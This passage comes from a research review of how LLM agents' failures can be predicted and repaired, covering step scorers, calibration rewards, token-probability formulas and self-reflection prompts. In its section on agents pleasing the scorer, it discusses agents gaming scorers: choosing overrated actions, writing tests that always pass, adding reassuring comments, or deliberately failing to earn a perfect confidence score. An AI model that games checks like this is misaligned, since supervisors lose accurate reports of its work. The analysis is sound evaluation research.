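The figures are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI's, which is an average reward. AgentPRM was clearly ahead on two of the three environments and level with the promise-only scorer on the third, BabyAI. With the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the agent using AgentPRM reached only 32.9% on TextCraft, the same as the better fine-tuned agent without search.

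Xi and colleagues also say that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers. That figure covers use, not training. When the agent makes several full attempts and the scorer picks one, the other scorers need far more attempts to match AgentPRM's results.

All 64 candidates in this search belong to the same task. The predictors in earlier sections would be useless here, because they mostly recognised hard tasks and were no better than chance at telling apart attempts at the same task. AgentPRM's scores must therefore contain information about the actions themselves, at least in small worlds where it trained on similar tasks, which an AUROC over many tasks can't show. But Xi and colleagues measured the agent's success, not the accuracy of the scores, so a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of success.

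### Training the agent to state better odds

An agent can estimate its own chance of success without a second model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, to write a confidence from 0 to 100 with every action. Hathidara prompted the model for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed, a question that *Last Step Matters* left out of its main experiment.

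The training method, *group-relative policy optimisation*, runs the agent several times on one task, scores each run against the group's average, and makes the above-average behaviour more likely. The group also supplies the labels. Every step in a successful attempt gets the label 1 and every step in a failed one gets 0. The agent's number at each step then earns the reward

1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²,

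which is 1 minus the *Brier score*, the squared error of a probability.

In this invented group of six attempts, two succeed, and each attempt is shown at one step:

| Attempt | Outcome | Stated confidence | Reward for the number | Total relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 80% | 0.96 | +0.84 |
| 2 | success | 40% | 0.64 | +0.52 |
| 3 | failure | 80% | 0.36 | −0.76 |
| 4 | failure | 40% | 0.84 | −0.28 |
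| 5 | failure | 20% | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| 6 | failure | 20% | 0.96 | −0.16 |

The last column is the sum of two differences. The first is the attempt's outcome minus the group's success rate of one third, and the second is the reward for the agent's estimate minus the group's average reward of 0.79. All four failures count against the agent, but the one it gave an 80% chance of success counts most.

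### Why honest numbers earn the most

A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for probabilities under which stating one's true estimate earns the highest expected reward. The Brier score is one. Suppose the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *c*. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)², and otherwise it is 1 − *c*². The expected reward is

E(*c*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*².

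Its slope is 2*p*(1 − *c*) − 2(1 − *p*)*c* = 2(*p* − *c*), which is positive while *c* is below *p* and negative above it, so the maximum is at *c* = *p*. The same formula can also be written as

E(*c*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what the agent states. If the true chance of success is 30%, an agent earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, 0.43 by stating 90%, and 0.70 by stating 0%.

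Some sensible-looking rewards train the agent to round every estimate to 0% or 100%. For example, the reward might be 1 minus the absolute difference between the agent's estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance of success is 30%, an honest estimate of 30% earns 0.58 on average, while an estimate of 0% earns 0.70.

Hathidara tried both rules and four others on recorded WebShop attempts and found no reliable difference among them. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88 for all six, compared with 0.56 for training without any reward for the number. AUROC only measures ranking, so this comparison could not detect the damage an improper rule does to calibration.

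In the experiments with live attempts, Hathidara added a small reward for numbers near the middle of the scale, to keep the agent from answering only 0 or 100. The added term, 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*), makes the rule improper again, because the best answer becomes (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 instead of *p*. An agent certain of failure should state 14%, and one with a 5% chance of success should state about 18%. The trained agents' numbers fit this. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and two versions trained with this term stated 16% on average. Two versions with a different term, which rewarded distance from the group's average, stated about 8%.

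### Gains from recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained the agent on recordings of one attempt per game, without letting it act. The agent learned to repeat the recorded action and attach a good estimate of success to it. Because there was only one attempt per game, this stage did not use contrasting attempts at the same task. On recordings not used in training, AUROC across all steps rose in each environment, including TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games.

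| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, with step number and length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

After training, the tenth of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

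The starting values make the improvement look larger than it is. The untrained agent often left out its estimate, and Hathidara counted a missing estimate as 50%. On WebShop, the agent gave a readable estimate only 8% of the time. On the steps where it gave one, its AUROC was already 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld.

The third row shows a bigger problem. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained confidence on two of the three environments, because failed attempts run longer. Some of the trained signal remains when the effects of both are removed, so the agent learned more than how long the attempt had run. The WebShop figure is the best of the three, but it is based on about 20 successful steps and has an interval from 0.77 to 0.91.

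### Gains from live attempts

In the second part, the agent acted in ALFWorld itself. In each of 120 rounds, it attempted four tasks six times each, for a total of 2,880 attempts. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards and a control that got no reward for the accuracy of its estimates.

The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and stayed at 0.43 in the control. Most of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Before training, its average confidence was 48%. It succeeded in 20% of attempts, but failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful ones. The trained agents' average squared errors were 0.044 to 0.054, depending on the version, which is the same range they would get by always guessing the success rate of the steps.

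The ranking results are better evidence of new knowledge. Over the first three steps of an attempt, where the step number doesn't help predict success, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. Among the tenth of those steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then tested separately how well the estimates recognised hard tasks and how well they recognised failing attempts. Between tasks, early AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90 after training, although only one of the four gains was statistically significant. Between successful and failed attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change. Hathidara had chosen this within-task comparison in advance as the main test, and none of the versions passed it.

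The group method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes down every estimate for that task, including the one at the first step. The agent can learn how a good attempt differs from a bad one only from groups with mixed outcomes, and an agent that fails 80% of the time produces fewer such groups. Before training, when the agent always chose its most likely answer, it estimated exactly 50% at the first step of each of 64 test tasks. After training, its first estimate gave some indication of which tasks it would solve.

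The other live tests are less clear. On TextWorld, within-task ranking improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, but a control without the reward for accurate numbers did about as well. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, went from 0.70 to 0.73 on ALFWorld, which could be chance. Live WebShop attempts succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to measure anything. Each live version was trained only once, so another run might order them differently.

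### A formula that uses token probabilities

Holistic Trajectory Calibration estimates the chance of success from the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents the method for developers who have only a few hundred labelled attempts. It computes 48 numbers from an attempt and combines them in a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

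| Family | Features | What they capture |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How token probabilities change from step to step and within a step |
| Position | 14 | Token probabilities in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | How much the probabilities vary within steps, and whether that changes |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and how many tokens each one has |

Suppose the agent's tokens have average probabilities of 0.92, 0.81, 0.60 and 0.95 in four steps. The last step alone would suggest that the agent is doing well. The dynamics features also include the drop of 0.21 at the third step and the rise of 0.35 at the fourth, so the regression can learn whether tasks with such a dip usually fail.

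Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on eight collections of questions, with 165 to 500 attempts from each, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the answers. These are results for a version that drops uninformative features:

| | Stated confidence: AUROC | Formula: AUROC | Stated confidence: calibration error | Formula: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
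| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the formula corrected the scale of the estimates almost completely but hardly improved their ranking. As with the live ALFWorld agent, much of the gain came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

Simple length measures also predicted success fairly well in a test that pooled all seven of the larger collections (3,446 attempts). The full formula had an AUROC of 0.84, and the five structure features, which contain no probabilities, reached 0.78. Pooling probably raises both figures, since a formula can rank attempts well just by distinguishing the easier collections from the harder ones.

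The formula predicts whether a finished attempt succeeded. It needs the whole attempt because 14 of its features describe the first and last steps and others count all the steps. Zhang and colleagues propose an early-warning version that would use partial attempts, and they prove that the best possible prediction can't get worse as more of the attempt becomes available. The proof is correct but doesn't show how good an early prediction would be. The experiments in *Last Step Matters* give some reason to doubt that it would be good, since classifiers that included token scores did no better than stated confidence halfway through a search task. A developer would at least have to refit the formula for each checkpoint, because at step 10 of 50 the "last step" is an ordinary middle step, and weights learned from final answers don't apply to it.

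### What each method needs

| | AgentPRM | Trained stated confidence | Token-probability formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | A separate language model | The agent itself | 48 weights and a constant |
| Attempts with known outcomes | 16 per task | Live: six per task, 2,880 in all. Recorded: one per task | One per question, up to 500 questions |
| Access to the agent | Its written record | Its weights | Its token probabilities |
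| When the estimate comes | At every action | At every action | After the attempt |
| Agents tested | Open models with up to 8 billion parameters | Open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and four open models |

All three methods need tasks with a checkable result, which rules out much ordinary office work. The formula takes by far the least compute to train, under a second once the attempts exist, but it needs token probabilities, which some providers, including Anthropic, don't supply. Training the agent to give its own estimates requires the model's weights, so only the model's owner or someone using an open model can do it. A separate scorer requires the least from the agent, because it only reads what the agent wrote and the results it got back. A user of a closed model could train one, but would have to run the agent many times on each task.

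### Scorers and stronger agents

The worked example showed that an estimate fitted to one agent can mislead a supervisor who applies it to an agent that repairs more of its mistakes. None of the three papers reports applying a scorer to a stronger agent than the one it was trained on, but two of their results are relevant.

Zhang and colleagues applied a formula fitted to one collection of questions to another, which also changes how often the agent succeeds. A formula fitted to MMLU-Pro, a set of broad knowledge questions, ranked attempts at Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted to the exam itself, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644. But its calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the formula fitted to the exam, because it had learned its scale on much easier questions. Rescaling the estimates can correct this kind of error.

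Training an agent can also change how a confidence signal ranks its steps. Hathidara measured how spread out the agent's token probabilities were at each step. Before the agent was trained on recordings, low spread predicted success with an AUROC of 0.67 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop, better than the agent's stated confidence. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.40 and 0.43. The token probabilities had become less spread out everywhere, and most of all on steps from failed attempts. An alarm based on the old agent's token probabilities would have worked slightly better reversed. The trained agent was the same model after a short course of training, so even an update that looks minor may break a scorer built on token probabilities. A scorer that reads the text of actions may be more reliable after an update, but that needs its own test.

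### Agents that learn to please the scorer

Every scorer makes mistakes, and an agent that selects for high scores will tend to pick actions the scorer has overrated. Xi and colleagues saw this in searches with the whole-attempt scorer and the smallest agent. On WebShop, success fell from 19.5% when the scorer chose among four candidates at each step to 18.5% with 16 and 8.0% with 64.

This can happen because more candidates give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one candidate in 50 is a bad action that the scorer wrongly gives a top score. The chance of at least one such action is 8% with four candidates and 73% with 64. If one appears, the search will keep it. With AgentPRM, success rose from 30.5% to 62.5% as the number of candidates grew from four to 64, so a better scorer can delay the problem up to at least that number.

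Training tests a scorer harder than search does, because the agent itself changes to raise its score. Xi and colleagues trained the 3B agent on BabyAI and TextCraft with AgentPRM's final score as its only reward, and its true performance improved more steadily than with the other scorers. The result is encouraging, but a small model in an environment with a handful of possible actions has few ways to raise its score without doing the task better. A coding agent could add reassuring comments or write tests that always pass, and both would be part of the scorer's input.

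Hathidara's reward is harder to game because it depends on the true outcome. The agent controls the outcome as well, however, and that opens another route. The expected reward for an honest number is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the outcome is certain, so an agent could earn a perfect score by failing every time and stating 0%. The separate reward for success prevents this. Adding its expected value *p* gives

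*p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*²,

which always rises with *p*. Deliberate failure never pays, but the incentive to improve is weak for an agent that usually fails. Going from a 20% to a 30% chance of success adds 0.05 to the combined reward, half of what it would add to the reward for success alone. On ALFWorld, the success rate neither fell nor rose, staying at 19 to 20%. The control, which had no reward for accurate numbers, didn't improve either, so the weaker incentive may not be the reason.

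Zhang and colleagues also suggest using their formula's estimate as a training reward. This looks like the riskiest of these uses because the agent's token probabilities can rise without any improvement in its work. That happened in Hathidara's recordings even though the agent wasn't rewarded for it. An agent rewarded for high token probabilities could simply learn to write more predictable text.

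## Reflection and self-monitoring prompts

A *self-monitoring prompt* is an instruction that makes the agent check, rate or criticise its own work during the task. It needs only a few lines of text, whereas a step-level estimator needs a large set of past attempts with known outcomes. The prompt can lead the agent to gather new evidence, for example by listing a folder it has just tried to create, or to reread old evidence, such as an error message it passed over. It can also lead the agent only to produce more text. In the experiments so far, new evidence has helped most reliably, and extra text without new evidence has often made results worse.

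### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents write down lessons from failed attempts and read them before trying again. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a set of program tests, a comparison with the known answer, a hand-written rule or another language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and the score and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead.
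4. The agent starts the task again with the lesson in its prompt. The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt.

The agent keeps at most three lessons, which stops the prompt from growing too long.

The household simulation ALFWorld signals when a task succeeds but not when it fails, so the researchers needed a way to decide that an agent was stuck. They ended an attempt if the agent repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. Under these rules, an agent running on GPT-3 that wrote lessons solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts each. A comparison agent that restarted under the same rules but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

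The rules catch loops but miss less obvious failures. The billing agent in the first section took six different steps, which would have triggered neither rule. A limit of 30 actions is also far too low for a job that needs hundreds. *Reflexion* reads the whole record after an attempt, but the same process can run during one. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that scores the record after every action and writes a new plan whenever the score is zero.

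A lesson can help even when its diagnosis is doubtful. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug and a lamp together on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its lesson, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, although it had only needed to stay at desk 1. But it also wrote that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next attempt it went there and succeeded.

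*Honest Lying* (2026) proposes counting a lesson as confabulated if its text never names the object that the task is about. The mug lesson would pass this check, so the check can catch only the crudest errors. The paper also calls an agent's memory "frozen" when at least half of the lessons after the first are near-copies of earlier ones.

### The signal that something failed

Reflexion depends on the evaluator. Shinn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 50 hard programming exercises in the language Rust, where the agent's evaluator was a set of tests it had written itself:

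| Agent runs its own tests | Agent writes lessons | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. But the eight-point difference is only four of the 50 exercises, and a larger set of exercises could change the ranking.

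The signal also has to be accurate. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 1.4% of the programs that passed all of the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion lowered the success rate from 80% to 77%. A false pass ends the loop early, so the agent never reflects on the error.

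Even an accurate signal may not be enough for an agent to improve. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its lessons were unhelpful.

### Reviewing an answer without outside help

On HotpotQA, the *Reflexion* agent was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct. Users usually can't give an agent this feedback because they don't know the answer themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reported gain from self-correction came from using the correct answers.

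In one experiment, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

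| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key determines which answers the model revises, the score can only go up, because the model never changes a correct answer. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing at random among the remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as it scored by reviewing its work, and GPT-4 to 91%, higher than it scored by reviewing its work. Most of the gain on these questions could therefore come from being told which answers were wrong.

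Without the answer key, the model has to recognise its own mistakes, and these models could not do this well enough. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a correct one with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. None of three wordings of the review prompt improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on these problems. The best wording gave 91.0%, compared with 91.5% for its first answers.

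Huang and colleagues also found two ways earlier experiments had made self-correction look better than it was. Some review prompts contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. On a task that required writing sentences with a given list of words, a first prompt that included the missing instructions scored 81.8%, and adding the review lowered this to 75.1%. Other experiments let the reviewing method use more answers than the baseline. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated a maths problem and produced nine answers in total, they reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

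All of these models date from 2023, and the questions needed no tools. An agent that reviews a plan can sometimes check it against observations, which a model answering from memory cannot do.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model can leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The errors ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in long solutions. The *blind spot* is

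1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when errors are in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

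Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, the related reasoning model. Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Exceptions included a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which corrected 91% of the simplest errors in the user's message but only 46% in its own reply.

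Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most of the conversations used to train ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind, while typical reasoning examples contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The 64.5% comes from errors that the researcher planted. When models saw their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, they caught 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of their own errors models could have corrected, but the effect is much smaller than the 64.5% suggests.

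The main test also included only wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often "Wait" would spoil a correct one. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps are wrong, and a prompt leads it to fix 60% of those but spoil 4% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, the agent fixes 30 mistakes and makes 38 new ones. A prompt used at every step therefore needs a very low rate of false corrections, but in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, false corrections outnumbered true ones.

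No published test seems to have repeated this design with agents partway through a task. The closest idea is to have one agent review another's work, so that the errors are no longer in the reviewer's own text. Kaddour and colleagues collected reviews of finished patches, and their results suggest that this does not solve the problem, because separate copies of the models still rated far too many bad patches as good.

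### Reflecting when confidence falls

Reviewing every step wastes effort on good steps and risks spoiling them. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's stated confidence to choose which steps to review. This method needs no training and, unlike the formula in the last section, no token probabilities.

With every action, the agent writes a confidence between 0 and 1 and explains what it is unsure about, what information might be missing, and what else it considered. Both stay in the agent's memory next to the action and the observation. For example, if the agent reads at the next step that it was 65% confident and hadn't yet seen the lamp it needs, it may search further before committing.

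If the confidence is below a threshold, 0.85 by default, the agent doesn't carry out the action. A second prompt shows it the rejected action and its own doubts and asks for a better response. The agent produces three responses in parallel, each of which it can revise up to three times. Every proposed action *a* then gets the score

S(*a*) = (sum of the confidences of the responses that propose *a*) / 3,

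and the agent carries out the action with the highest score. If its memory holds only the last five steps and the doubts remain, it loads the full record and tries once more.

In an ALFWorld example, the agent had to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. The bowl was on desk 1, where the agent stood, and the lamp was elsewhere. The agent proposed to "look" again, with a confidence of 0.80, and explained that looking again was unlikely to help. Since 0.80 is below 0.85, it reflected. The three responses proposed examining the desk, going to a side table and going to a shelf. The paper gives a confidence only for the shelf, 0.85, so suppose the others had 0.60 and 0.80:

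| Proposed action | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Examine desk 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Go to side table 1 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Go to shelf 1 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The agent went to the shelf. If two responses had each proposed the side table with a confidence of 0.70, the side table would have scored 0.47 and won, so agreement can outweigh confidence.

The full record of the attempt shows that reflection doesn't always help:

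| Step | First proposal | Confidence | Action taken | Confidence after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine desk 1 | 0.80 | Look | 0.90 |
| 2 | Look | 0.80 | Examine desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Look | 0.80 | Go to shelf 1 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Go to desk 1 | 0.70 | Examine shelf 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Go to shelf 3 | 0.80 | Go to dresser 1 | 0.85 |

At steps 1 and 2, the agent swapped one useless action for another and became more confident. At step 3 it left the desk, and at step 5 it reached the dresser, where the lamp was. It then fetched the bowl and finished. The plain agent spent all 50 steps near the desk, mostly picking up the bowl and putting it down again, and its confidence on the last step was still 0.85.

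### What the confidence trigger gained

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with several others on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 WebShop tasks. The plain agent uses *ReAct*, a common design that alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent (ReAct) | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflexion, after two failed attempts | 67.9% | 30.7% |
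| Self-check at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Six samples at every step, majority vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence kept in memory, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection on low confidence, nothing kept in memory | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain came with reflection and sampling. Keeping confidence in memory added only two points to the success rate, but it improved the confidence estimates, cutting last-step calibration error on ALFWorld from 0.31 to 0.11. The full method solved about seven more ALFWorld tasks and eight more WebShop tasks than majority voting, so part of its advantage over the plain agent may come from sampling more actions.

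Of the 140 ALFWorld tasks, the method solved 20 of the 51 that the plain agent failed, and it failed five of the 89 that the plain agent solved. This difference is unlikely to be chance. The paper says that the method corrected 14.3% of the plain agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes, but these percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. In one of the spoiled attempts, the agent had correctly identified a pen, reflected because its confidence was slightly low, began to wonder whether it was a pencil, and ran out of steps searching elsewhere.

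Across the thresholds tested, the agent's confidence rose in more than 91% of reflections. Some increase makes sense if the new action is better, but confidence often rose more in failed attempts than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which the agent reasons its way to a plausible but wrong plan and then trusts it. A supervisor who reads only the confidence after reflection would miss many of the doubts that triggered the reflection.

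The confidence threshold for reflection strongly affects how much computing is needed. In a separate comparison with the full record in memory, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 36% to 77%, probably because agents often state a confidence of exactly 0.85. Success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%, a gain of six tasks.

The paper argues that reflection is worth the extra tokens because it prevents long, futile attempts. It estimates that an attempt on ALFWorld uses about 1.4 times as many tokens with reflection. In the table above, success rose by a factor of only 1.17, so each success takes about 20% more tokens. The next section looks at whether starting again would be a better use of the same tokens.

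The method can also review a plan before the agent acts on it. When asked for a report on the spending of elderly people in Japan up to 2050, the agent first planned four searches and rated its confidence at 0.88, below the 0.95 threshold for research tasks. After reflection, it planned nine searches, including one for official population projections. Report quality improved only slightly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from an average score of 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100, and the same model judged the reports.

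The trigger can work only if the agent doubts the right steps. After a silent failure, the agent has little reason to report low confidence, and the coding agents in earlier sections were often confident about repairs that failed. The prompt asks only for "your confidence level", which could mean confidence in the action or in the whole task. Attempts were limited to 50 steps. According to the paper, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters are less able to state their uncertainty.

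### A reflecting agent under stress

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that an agent that reflected did slightly worse than one that didn't when conditions got harder. The agents did 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Some versions of the tasks reworded the request, added irrelevant details or included corrections. In half of the runs, 15 to 20% of the tool calls failed or returned altered data.

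| Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original wording | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Success, heaviest rewording | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Recovery from tool faults | 38 of 47 | 35 of 52 |
| Extra tool calls after a fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Each success rate covers 80 runs, so the gap under the heaviest rewording is 72 successes against 69. The difference in recovery is larger but could also be due to chance. Gupta suggests that the plain agent recovers better because it just retries. This would make sense for a timeout, which is weak evidence of a bad plan. An agent that stops to reconsider after a timeout may abandon a good plan.

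The tasks were also short, averaging two to five tool calls. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the benchmark covers only two models. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that reflection makes an agent more robust, but they don't show that it worsens performance on long tasks.

### Plans, progress notes and scheduled checks

Many agents on long tasks keep a list of planned steps or write notes on their progress. Controlled tests of these habits seem scarce, although the confidence memory of Zhang and colleagues is a kind of progress note. When the researchers cut the agent's history to a single step, the agent with stored confidence and doubts still did 5 points better than the plain agent. A note can therefore preserve some of what the agent loses when its history no longer fits in its context. The original observations still helped. At the default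 threshold, the method solved 87.9% of the tasks with the full record and 82.9% when it started from the last five steps and loaded the rest only if doubts remained.

Notes can also preserve mistakes, such as the billing agent's false entry in the change log. When the log is read back, the false statement appears in a tool's output instead of the agent's own reply. Based on Tsui's results, that might make the error easier to correct, but the reader would first need a reason to doubt the entry.

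The evidence for scheduled checks is weak so far. With the self-check at every step in the table above, the agent completed four more ALFWorld tasks and about six more WebShop tasks, out of 140 each. Kraishan's instruction to check every tool result made no difference when tested on injected faults. Neither test involved tasks with hundreds of steps, where an agent has more time to drift from its instructions and a regular reminder might help more.

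### Sorting prompts by what they add

The lost-files session with Gemini CLI shows why it matters what a prompt adds. After mkdir failed, three kinds of instruction would have had different chances of saving the files, depending on whether the command had printed an error:

| What the prompt adds | Possible instruction after mkdir | If mkdir printed an error | If mkdir printed nothing unusual | Prompts tested in experiments |
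|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | List the parent folder | Reveals the failure | Reveals the failure | Reflexion with program tests |
| A fresh reading of old evidence | Reread the last result | Can reveal the failure | Reveals nothing | Loading the full record, adding "Wait" |
| Only more words | Consider whether the plan is sound | Probably reveals nothing | Reveals nothing | Reviewing an answer from memory |

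The plan was sound, so an agent that reviewed only the plan would have had no reason to stop. Telling an agent to be honest can also miss problems, since the instruction that Kaynar and colleagues tested did not help with truncated data.

The same reflection prompt can have different effects at different steps. In the bowl example, reflection only produced more words at steps 1 and 2, but at step 3 it led the agent to a place it hadn't searched. The prompt allowed that move but didn't require it. For a file operation, a developer can instead require a read-after-write check in the instruction, so that the agent looks at the result however confident it says it is.

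## Acting on a warning: when interrupting an agent helps or harms

The reflection prompts in the last section rescued some attempts and spoiled others. An *intervention* is anything a person or program does to an attempt because of a warning, such as a pause, a forced reflection, a restart or a handover. Any intervention can rescue or spoil an attempt. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the warning is right and how the agent reacts to the interruption.

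### The break-even point

Suppose a monitor flags 100 attempts, and 64 of them would fail if nobody intervened. An intervention that rescues 20% of the 64 saves 12.8 attempts. If it also spoils 40% of the 36 that would have succeeded, it loses 14.4, for a net loss of 1.6 attempts.

In general, let *p* be the share of flagged attempts that would have failed, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of the others that it spoils. Then

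gain per flagged attempt = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

The gain is positive when *p* × *r* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *d*. Collecting the terms with *p* gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so an intervention pays when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4, the break-even point is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If an intervention never spoils a good attempt, it helps on average at any *p* above zero.

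The 64% comes from the research agents in *Last Step Matters*. It is the share of failures among attempts whose stated confidence was below 90% at the halfway point. The table applies the same illustrative *r* and *d* to the paper's other measurements:

| Confidence read | Flag if below | Flagged attempts that fail (*p*) | Flagged per 100 attempts | Gain per 100 flagged | Gain per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
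| Halfway | 90% | 64% | 93 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Halfway | 80% | 68% | 57 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| At the end | 90% | 88% | 54 | +12.8 | +6.9 |
| At the end | 80% | 95% | 30 | +17.0 | +5.1 |

Halfway through the task, the monitor is too close to the break-even point for either threshold to matter much, but at the end the gain is clear. The stricter alarm in the last row is right more often but gains less because it misses more failures.

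### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested interventions on agents while they worked. They trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at HotpotQA and GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that can require web use and reasoning. The critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data, but there were only 21 of these tasks, so it may have scored well partly by recognising which were hard.

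When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers ran both methods with raw and with rescaled critic scores, which makes four versions. Each attempt allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

| Tasks | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with it, worst to best version |
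|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7 to 54.7% |
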